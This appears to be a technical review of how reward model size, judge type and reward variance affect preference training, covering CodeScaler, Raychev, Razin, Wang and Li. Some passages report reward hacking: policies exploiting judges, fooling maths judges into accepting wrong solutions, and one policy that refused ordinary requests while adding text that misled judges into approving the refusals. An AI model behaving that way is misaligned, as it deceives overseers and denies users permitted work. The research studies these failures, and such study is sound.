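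On AIME25, the policy trained with the 72B reward model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the 7B model. The competition has 30 problems, so this is roughly one more problem solved. On code benchmarks the difference was within 1 point. The recipe leaves maths prompts out of this stage, so the AIME25 gain probably doesn't come from the larger reward model scoring maths answers better. In an earlier experiment, including maths prompts had lowered the AIME25 score by 2 points. The team also found that preference training tends to make reasoning less repetitive and wordy, which helps with later problems. A reward model that limits length might therefore improve maths indirectly, but the team didn't test this.

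### Code that tests can check

Developers can check whether a program is correct by running it against tests, so preference labels and benchmark scores for programming problems are more reliable than those based on votes or opinions. *CodeScaler* first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24,000 programming problems, with test results as the reward. It then collected the programs this model wrote during training and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one, which gave about 52,600 comparisons. It also added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem.

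They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, this time using the reward model instead of the tests. The scores below are averages over four programming benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 |
| General reward model, 8B | 29.33 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 38.56 |
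| Running the tests | 37.01 |

Each increase in reward model size improved the results, and the gain per doubling was nearly the same from 1.7B to 4B as from 4B to 8B. Training with the 4B reward model worked as well as training with test results, and training with the 8B model worked better. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's more detailed scores, since a test result gives the same low mark to a program with one small bug as to a hopeless one.

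Size still mattered less than training data. The 8B CodeScaler was trained from the Skywork model, the general 8B reward model in the table. Part of the difference between them comes from two safeguards in CodeScaler, which gives zero reward to programs that aren't valid code and keeps all other rewards positive. Adding these safeguards to the general model raises its average to about 32.0. The remaining 6.6 points come from training on code comparisons and are about twice the gain from increasing the reward model's size from 1.7B to 8B.

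The answers the reward model scored during GRPO were also much like those it had learned from, because its training examples came from the same starting policy on the same problems. This similarity made scoring easier, an advantage that reward models for chat rarely have.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the smallest and largest reward models in each study. The ratio is the reward model's size divided by the policy's size, and gains are in points.

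| Work | Policy | Reward models | Ratio | Reasoning, maths or code | Chat and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 2 | 13B | 13B, 70B | 1 to 5.4 | reasoning +1.9, code −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 3 | 8B | 8B, 70B | 1 to 8.8 | reasoning +3.8, code −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B | 9B, 32B | 1 to 3.6 | reasoning +1.1 to +1.7 | lower on AlignBench |
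| Wang and colleagues (Nvidia) | 7B | 7B to 72B | 1 to 10 | AIME25 about +3, code within 1 | higher on Arena Hard with style control |
| *CodeScaler* | 8B | 1.7B to 8B | 0.2 to 1 | code +3.2 | – |

The effect of reward model size depended a good deal on the kind of task. Larger reward models helped with mathematics or reasoning in every study that measured them, while results on chat were mixed. Static accuracy followed a similar pattern, with size improving results on objective tests more than on subjective ones. The largest gains on code came in the two studies that trained reward models on programs labelled as correct or incorrect. CodeScaler gained 3.2 points, and Hou's four pairs of runs gained between 0.3 and 3.3 points.

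Label noise is the explanation researchers suggest most often, but it has the least direct support. Ivison and colleagues suspected that the mixture helped the 13B reward model on RewardBench far more than the 70B one because the 70B model had enough capacity to fit the mixture's noisy StackExchange votes. Hou's team offered the same explanation for AlignBench. Nvidia's team reports nearly the opposite, that its larger reward models were less affected by misleading stylistic patterns in the data. Both could be true, because memorizing wrong labels takes capacity, whereas even a small model can learn a simple rule like preferring long answers. No study in the table varied the noise and the size of the reward model together.

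*CodeScaler* tested the quality of labels, but without varying model size at the same time. Reward models trained on comparisons from carefully verified problems produced better policies than those trained on comparisons from synthetic problems with automatically written tests, by 0.7, 2.6 and 4.4 points on three benchmarks. In a second experiment, the researchers counted a program as good if it passed more than 70% of its tests, rather than all of them. The average score fell from 38.56 to 37.94, which they attribute to noisier labels. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because the looser rule improved results on the two sets of contest problems, and most of the fall came from a single benchmark of basic Python tasks.

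The ratio of reward model size to policy size doesn't predict the gains well. CodeScaler's reward models were never larger than the policy and still brought one of the biggest improvements, while a reward model 5.4 times the size of the policy raised Ivison's overall average by 0.6. The strongest evidence that the ratio matters comes from a separate experiment in which Hou and colleagues kept a 32B reward model and enlarged the policy from 9B to 200B. The average training gain across three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. They suggest that inaccurate rewards may be limiting the gains of larger policies.

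However, a stronger policy may have less room to improve. *CodeScaler* allows a rough check, because some of its runs used test results as the reward instead of a reward model. In those runs, the gain from training fell from 12.1 points with an 8B policy to 7.3 with a 14B one. With the learned reward, it fell only from 13.6 to 11.6. Larger policies can therefore gain less from training even when no reward model limits them.

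Benchmarks that favour length could produce a reversal like the one on AlignBench. If a small reward model encourages long, well-formatted answers and the judge scores them highly, the small model will appear to train the better policy. Nvidia's runs show that correcting for style can change the conclusion on Arena Hard. Hou's team reported no such correction for AlignBench, so their result could reflect overfitting by the large reward model, bias towards style in the benchmark, or both.

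The amount of training probably matters as well. Under Gao's law, the advantage of a larger reward model grows as the policy moves further from its starting point. Ivison's runs used a KL penalty, which limits that distance, while Nvidia's comparison used none and found a clear difference in behaviour between sizes. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for longer, AlpacaEval scores kept improving, but scores on GSM8K and on a test of following exact instructions fell. The apparent value of a larger reward model can therefore depend on when researchers stop training and which benchmark they use.

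## When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

In Ivison's experiments, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the policy with the lowest average score, but in Nvidia's, the top-scoring reward model trained the best chat policy. Both studies compared only a few reward models. Raychev and colleagues compared reward models' static accuracy with their usefulness for training more systematically, using ten generative reward models of five sizes.

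### Direct judges and reasoning judges

The task was to write short stories, which no program can check for correctness. Raychev's team used LitBench, a set of story pairs that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt, where the story with more votes counts as better. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs as the gold model, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold model then relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, and the team trained judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters on those labels.

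The researchers trained two judges at each size. The direct judge output only a verdict and was trained to imitate the gold labels. The reasoning judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict and was trained with GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts. On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold model more often than the direct judge did at every size.

Each judge then chose between pairs of the policy's own stories in online DPO. It compared every pair in both orders, and the training program dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Throughout training, the gold model compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 300 means winning about 85%.

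In seven of the eight matched settings, the policy trained by the direct judge reached the higher peak:

| Policy | Judges | Direct judge's lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
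| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the gold model's comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so random variation between runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

### Judge size and policy size

Larger direct judges trained better 4B policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The average rating of a run's five best snapshots rose from 1467 with a 4B judge to 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Larger reasoning judges also trained better policies, but the gains were less steady. The rating was 1488 with the 8B reasoning judge and only 1437 with the 14B one.

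Raychev and colleagues fitted the ratings as a linear function of the logarithms of judge size and policy size. For direct judges, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the gains are 116 and 119. The fit has six coefficients and only 16 data points, so it describes these runs and shouldn't be used to predict others.

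The best way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the kind of judge. With direct judges, an 8B policy with a 4B judge scored higher than a 4B policy with an 8B judge, 1645 to 1513. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge scored higher, 1488 to 1402.

Larger policies did better under direct judges at every size. Under reasoning judges, the 8B policy also reached the highest peak, but its rating began to fall after about step 130. The 4B policy peaked near step 320, and the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. A larger policy may find a judge's flaws sooner, but the researchers did not test this. The larger policies' earlier peaks do not clearly contradict Gao's finding that larger and smaller policies overoptimise at nearly the same KL divergence, because a larger policy can reach that divergence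 in fewer steps.

The decline looks like ordinary overoptimisation. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy kept rising from step 320 to step 460, while the gold rating fell by about 300 points. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with direct judges.

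### A less accurate checkpoint of the same judge

Comparing checkpoints of a single judge removes the difference in format. Raychev's team saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps of its own training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version trained the better policy. So the last 3 points of accuracy needn't improve the policy, though the experiment was small and used fewer prompts than the main runs.

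Larger gains in accuracy did help. With 4B judges that had not been fine-tuned, policies peaked at 476 (direct judge) and 542 (reasoning judge). With the fine-tuned versions, they peaked at 961 (direct) and 803 (reasoning). The reasoning judge trained the better policy before fine-tuning, so the later reversal probably has more to do with how the judges learned than with reasoning itself. Raychev and colleagues suggest that GRPO rewards the final verdict whether or not the reasoning is sound. A judge could learn arguments that give the right verdict on human stories but fail on the policy's stories, though they did not test this either.

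Even two judges with equal accuracy can have different effects, because accuracy doesn't measure how much each error changes the policy. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability margin of the better answer over the worse one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss is $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $\ell_-=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it doesn't. The gradients with respect to the policy's parameters are

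$$\nabla\ell_+=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta,\qquad \nabla\ell_-=\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta$$

Since $\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=1$, a wrong label changes the gradient by $\beta\nabla\Delta$, whose size varies from pair to pair. Errors that all push the policy in one direction, such as always preferring the more sentimental ending, add up, while scattered errors partly cancel.

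### Dependence on the gold model

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the direct and reasoning judges differed in both answer format and training objective. The choice of gold model may also have favoured the direct judges, because it was a direct judge from the same Qwen3 family, trained in the same way. On stories unlike the human ones, the gold model and the direct judges might share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, and a policy that satisfied those preferences would get a high rating without writing better stories.

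A follow-up with another judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, was inconclusive. It compared the best snapshots from two of the settings on 40 prompts each. The policy trained by a direct judge won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4B parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14B. The overall win rate was 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%.

The follow-up suggests that the gold model overstated the advantage. The gold model's ratings imply that the direct judges' policies should have won about 69% and 82% of these comparisons. The intervals for their win rates under the second judge were lower, at 28.5% to 57.8% and 47.0% to 75.8% respectively. A policy could also get high gold ratings despite obvious flaws. With a 4B policy and 4B judges, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line.

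There is still a mismatch between static accuracy and training value. Raychev's team measured both against the same gold model, and agreement with that model on human stories didn't predict which judge would train the policy that the gold model rated higher. The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the direct judges' policies.

### A study with the opposite ranking

In a similar experiment with a gold model that reasons, policies trained with reasoning judges were rated higher than those trained with direct judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold model and trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Direct judges ranged from 1.7B to 14B, and every policy trained with one eventually overoptimised. Larger direct judges generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline,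 but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept gaining in gold score.

Here too, the judge with higher static agreement with the gold model trained the worse policy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B direct judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, but the policy trained with the reasoning judge got a far higher gold score.

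However, that score didn't reflect quality. Liu and colleagues read one such policy's answers and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that misled judges into approving the refusals. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena Hard, which uses a different judge. A policy trained with a reasoning judge can therefore exploit the gold model too, in which case the experiment doesn't detect overoptimisation.

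The two studies may conflict less than they seem. In both, the judge that trained the better policy used the same format as the gold model. Liu's reasoning judges also began by imitating the gold model's written reasoning, whereas Raychev's learned only from whether their verdicts were right. When Liu's team left out the imitation stage, the 4B judge's agreement fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but its policies overoptimised much like those trained by direct judges. How closely a judge follows the gold model's way of judging may therefore matter more than whether it reasons. Developers who want to satisfy people can't copy this advantage directly, because human votes come without written reasoning.

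### Reward variance

Raychev's judges only chose between two stories. A reward model that gives numerical scores also determines how far apart the answers are, which static accuracy ignores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this spacing controls how fast reinforcement learning can improve a policy. They measure it by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

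$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of the reward model's scores is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the policy writes independently. Answers that the policy almost never writes contribute very little to it.

To see why low variance slows training, suppose that the policy has a separate logit for every answer. A small step of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to

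$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers. The change is large only if the policy writes the answer fairly often and its score is far from the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

In this example with invented numbers, one prompt has four answers, from A (the best) to D (the worst), and two rewards rank them identically.

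| Answer | Even reward | Top-heavy reward | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 49% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 33% | 49% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.01 | 33% | 1% |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 33% | 1% |

For the weak policy, the reward variance is 0.063 with the even reward and 0.008 with the top-heavy one. The even reward raises B's logit by 0.097 and lowers D's by 0.101, so the policy quickly learns to prefer B to D. With the top-heavy reward, those logits change by only 0.0004 and 0.006. The top-heavy reward strongly favours A, but the policy writes A so rarely that A's logit rises by only 0.009.

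The top-heavy reward is better for the strong policy. Its variance is 0.194, against 0.030 for the even reward, because the policy mostly chooses between A and B and only the top-heavy reward separates them widely. It raises the logit of A nearly three times as much. Both rewards have perfect accuracy, so an accuracy benchmark couldn't show which one suits which policy.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the learned one. For policies with one logit per answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly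 but scores one good answer far above the rest.

Spacing doesn't matter in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. It also can't directly explain Raychev's results, since online DPO used only the judges' choices.

### Testing reward variance

Razin's team tested the theory with a 2.8B Pythia policy and a separate reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth copied the gold reward but divided it by a thousand on half of the prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale before training the policy, so that differences in variance wouldn't just reflect larger numbers.

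The perfectly accurate reward model had the lowest variance and raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the six models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, though the deliberately handicapped sixth model strongly influenced that figure. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the gold reward itself, which had a lower variance. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards than under the gold reward.

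Variance predicted the gain in gold reward less well in other versions of the experiment. The correlation was 0.41 with a 1B policy, and 0.26 when that policy's initial training used the same data as the reward models.

Measured accuracy also depended on which answers the researchers tested. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate of the five on such answers, at 76%, and the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%. The one trained only on the policy's answers scored 63% on UltraFeedback answers and 66% on the policy's. A typical benchmark would have ranked the first model much higher, although reward models of that kind tended to train poor policies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this problem by periodically retraining the reward model on the original comparisons, reweighted to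 match the current policy's answers. This produced a better final policy without new data.

In a second experiment, Razin's team used four public reward models to train several policies. The table gives the gain in gold reward for the policies that, before this experiment, had only been trained on example answers with supervised learning.

| | GRM-Gemma, 2B | GRM-Llama, 3B | Tülu, 8B | RM-Gemma, 2B |
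|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 88.4 | 90.9 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Gain, Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Gain, Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Gain, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Gain, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |

High variance isn't enough for a reward model to train a good policy. RM-Gemma had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy for all four policies, and it produced the largest gains in its own reward. With Pythia 2.8B, its own reward rose by 0.583, twice as much as GRM-Llama's, but the gold reward rose by only 0.094, the smallest gain among the four reward models.

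The best reward model changed with the policy's size in both families, and the largest reward model was best for only one of the four policies. But these reversals are fragile. The first two reward models are nearly tied with others in some rows, and the 8B reward model lost its lead when Razin's team retrained the 1B Llama policy with GRPO.

### Errors that do little harm

Reward variance is an average over all the policy's answers. In later work from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) look at individual errors. They point out that some errors speed up learning, and that a wrong score usually does little harm if the policy rarely writes the answer or if the score is below the policy's average, since the answer then won't become more likely.

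Suppose that the true reward is 1 for an excellent answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and that the policy writes the excellent answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit rises by $0.2\times1.42=0.284$ and the excellent one's by only $0.01\times1.62=0.016$. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, and progress nearly stops because the reward then varies little from one sampled answer to the next. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer's logit rises. Shang's team proved that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

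They used this idea to adjust static accuracy by not counting an error when the reward model scores the worse answers below the policy's average. They trained four policies of 1B to 3B parameters with each of 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than unadjusted accuracy, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

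### Where accuracy did limit exploitation

Static accuracy was more informative in an experiment on grade-school mathematics, where the correct answers are known, so no gold model is needed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on GSM8K with judges that saw the solution but not the reference answer. Wang measured how much training increased the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, on a scale where 0 means no increase and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong solution.

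Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. With the 0.5B policy, the score fell from 0.98 for a 1.5B Qwen judge to 0.82 for a 3B one and 0.37 for a 7B one. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the score had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how well the judge separated right from wrong solutions before training.

But a more accurate judge mainly kept the policy from getting worse. The 0.5B policy solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. After 150 steps, it still solved 33% when trained with the 7B judge but only 9% with the 1.5B judge. No judge raised either policy's average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Training the 1.5B policy on the correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so it could have improved more than it did with the judges.

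Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the judge's own quality from its advantage over the policy. The judge's model family also mattered a great deal. Among judges with 7B to 8B parameters, the scores were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

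## Rankings of training methods that change with model size

Developers often compare training methods on small models, which take less compute to train, and then use the best method on a large model. This works only if the ranking of methods stays the same as models grow. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that the ranking changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of five offline methods on a 1.5B model and the best on a 7B model.

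### Eight methods at four sizes

Li trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, all of which already followed instructions. All of the study's roughly 240 runs used oxRL, Li's own training software, which keeps the data loading, optimiser and evaluation the same for every method.

Five of the eight methods are offline: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The other three are online methods based on GRPO, and Li ran them only at the two smaller sizes.

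The models were trained on GSM8K's 7,473 practice problems and then tested on its 1,319 test problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the prescribed format. LoRA, in the table below, uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

| GSM8K score (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
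| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 18.04 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 16.00 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

IPO and KTO scored between fine-tuning and DPO at both 1.5B and 7B, but fine-tuning and DPO swapped places, so the ranking at 7B is almost exactly the reverse of the one at 1.5B.

The reversal appears only on the task the models were trained on. On three general benchmarks of science questions and common sense, SimPO came last at both 1.5B and 7B, but all the methods were within a point of one another. At 1.5B, Li also tested five methods on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their scores ranged from 26.50% to 27.04%, a difference of less than one standard error, which is too small to support Li's description of the order as another reversal.

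### Gains over the untrained model

To check that LoRA didn't cause the reversal, Li compared LoRA runs at 3B and 7B. DPO's score rose by 67.9 points between these sizes and SimPO's by 78.9, and Li attributes both increases to scale. But the untrained model's score rose by 65.1 points too, so most of the increase has nothing to do with preference training. The gains over the untrained model show what training added:

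| Gain with LoRA (points) | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +5.3 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | −3.8 | +10.0 |

DPO's gain grew by less than 3 points. SimPO changed much more, from doing harm to giving the largest gain. Fine-tuning nearly stopped helping.

SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is 26 questions out of 1,319. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, that is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. SimPO's lead over fine-tuning is 124 questions, or about 6 standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, because both models answered the same questions.

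### Answer format

Li also scored the answers with a flexible rule that accepts a correct number in other formats. The 1.5B and 3B scores come from Li's original runs, before the reruns described below.

| GSM8K score, flexible rule (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 62.93 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.57 | 44.28 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 49.81 | 42.91 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 43.06 | 40.56 | 80.97 |

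Under this rule, DPO beats SimPO at all three sizes, and SimPO ranks fourth of the five offline methods at 7B. DPO leads SimPO at 7B by about 2.8 standard errors, so its lead is better supported than SimPO's lead under the strict rule. DPO still goes from trailing fine-tuning by 5.8 points at 1.5B to leading it by 4.7 at 7B.

Li attributes the reversal to answer format. Li argues that by 7B a model can solve most of the problems, so the methods differ mainly in how reliably they teach it to format its answers. SimPO has no reference model, which may leave the trained model freer to learn the format. As evidence, Li cites the strict score minus the flexible score, which at 7B is +4.9 points for SimPO, −1.1 for DPO, −1.7 for IPO, −2.3 for KTO and −3.9 for fine-tuning.

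The negative differences suggest formatting problems, since the flexible rule found correct answers that the strict rule missed. On at least 64 questions, SimPO's model gave the right number in the right format, but the flexible rule marked it wrong. In the standard version of this test, the flexible rule takes the last number in the text, so SimPO's positive difference probably arose because the model kept writing after it had answered, not because its formatting was unusually good.

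It also means the flexible rule is unfair to SimPO. A rule that accepted an answer found either way would give SimPO at least 85.8% and DPO at least 85.0%. The two may solve the problems about equally well at 7B, in which case SimPO caught up with DPO without overtaking it.

Format was a far bigger problem at 3B, where the untrained model scored 62.9% under the flexible rule and 10.7% under the strict one. All three methods lowered this model's flexible score by 19 to 22 points, leaving it below that of the fine-tuned 1.5B model, even though fine-tuning and DPO raised its strict score. SimPO, which trains without a reference model, had the worst formatting at this size, so training without one doesn't always help a model learn the format.

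Part of this change in ranking may come from how Li tested the models. The prompts for the 0.5B models contained only the problem, whereas those for the 1.5B and 7B models began with eight solved examples, which also demonstrate the format. Li doesn't specify which prompt the 3B models received. The ranking still changes substantially between 1.5B and 7B, where both prompts included the examples.

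### Repeated runs and LoRA

Li planned to repeat the runs with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary, but the software never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data. Every offline run therefore used the examples in the same order, and repeated runs gave nearly identical results. For instance, DPO scored 51.18% at 1.5B with all three seeds.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Fine-tuning still came first and SimPO last, but SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with individual runs between 36.9% and 41.1%. At 3B, two DPO runs differed by 4 points.

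Li did not repeat the 7B runs. The published spread of zero for SimPO and DPO at 7B is due to the bug, and each score effectively comes from a single run. At 1.5B, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points for DPO and 1.8 for SimPO. If the 7B models vary as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, which is nearly as large as SimPO's lead. Fine-tuning is too far behind for this variation to change its rank.

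The second complication is that Li trained all the 7B models with LoRA, but trained every parameter of the smaller models in the main comparison. Li's LoRA runs at 3B scored almost the same as the full runs, which suggests that LoRA made little difference. But some of the scores are suspiciously identical. SimPO scored 6.90% at 3B in the original run, the run after the bug fix and the LoRA run, and fine-tuning scored 18.04% in both the original and LoRA runs. These may be coincidences, or a result may have been entered twice, so the 3B runs are weaker evidence about LoRA than they seem.

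The 7B runs may also have processed more data than the 3B runs, although the published settings are the same for all sizes. Fine-tuning took 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B on the same type of processor. A 7B model has a little over twice as many parameters, and LoRA normally reduces the computation needed for training, so model size alone can't explain a 27-fold increase. The learning rate, $10^{-6}$ at every size, is low for LoRA and might be one reason why fine-tuning barely changed the 7B model.

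### SimPO's settings

Li used $\beta=0.1$ for both DPO and SimPO. This is a common choice for DPO, but Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, at least 20 times as high. Li writes that the comparison of DPO variants used each method's published defaults, but the $\beta$ listed for SimPO doesn't fit that description.

The same $\beta$ produces a much smaller margin in SimPO than in DPO, because SimPO averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens while DPO sums them. If $\beta=0.1$, both answers have 100 tokens, and training raises the preferred answer's log-probability lead by 0.5 per token, DPO's margin grows by $0.1\times50=5$ and SimPO's by $0.1\times0.5=0.05$.

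Li set SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. If $\Delta$ is the winner's lead in average log-probability per token, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta$$

The factor $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$ determines how strongly each pair affects the training update. It should be large for pairs that the model orders wrongly and small for pairs that it already orders well.

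| | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lead per token that meets the target | 5 | 0.25 |
| Push on a pair with $\Delta=-0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Push on a pair with $\Delta=0.5$ | 0.61 | 0.38 |

With $\beta=0.1$, training pushes almost equally hard on both pairs. It also has practically no stopping point, since a lead of 5 per token means the winner's tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the loser's. The small $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, but Li's optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, so the steps don't shrink in proportion.

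A setting like this could damage a small model that writes many similar right and wrong solutions, because training keeps lowering the probability of the text they share. A stronger model might be damaged less. Li did not test this, and the low scores at 0.5B to 3B may be due more to $\beta=0.1$ than to SimPO itself. Since the setting was the same at every size, SimPO's improvement relative to the other methods still needs an explanation, but a developer who tuned $\beta$ at each size might find a different ranking.

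### Who wrote the answers

Supervised fine-tuning and the preference methods also used different data. Fine-tuning trained models to imitate the solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems. A weak model can learn a lot from the supplied solutions, but a 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may write equally good ones. This difference in data alone could explain why fine-tuning lost its lead.

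Li doesn't specify whether the model at each size generated its own preference pairs. If so, the 7B model probably learned from better preferred responses and from rejected responses that were closer to correct. If one model generated all the pairs, they resembled the usual output of some sizes more than others. Either way, the data, or at least how well they suited the model, changed with model size.

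Such differences can change scores by more than SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B to write code, and changed only which model wrote the rejected answers. They first trained each model to imitate correct GPT-4o programs for about 76,000 problems. They then trained it with DPO on about 24,000 other problems, using a correct GPT-4o program as the preferred answer and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected answer.

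In all 18 combinations that Cai and colleagues tried, models of every size did better when the rejected responses in their training pairs came from a smaller model rather than from the model itself. As they gradually replaced rejected responses from the original 14B model with ones from a 1B Llama model, the share of test problems the trained 14B model solved per attempt rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. In mathematics, rejected responses from a 3B model raised the 14B model's score by 1.9 points compared with those from the original 14B model.

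Their explanation starts from the first step of DPO training, when the policy and the reference model are still identical. For a single pair, the step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the winning and losing answers have in common. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. If the losing program returns the smallest number, the contrast between largest and smallest is clear. If it returns the largest number, but zero when all the numbers are negative, it shares the correct operation with the winner, and only the wrong lower limit of zero remains after the subtraction. Large models tend to make this second kind of mistake, and after imitating good programs they already give such near misses a high probability.

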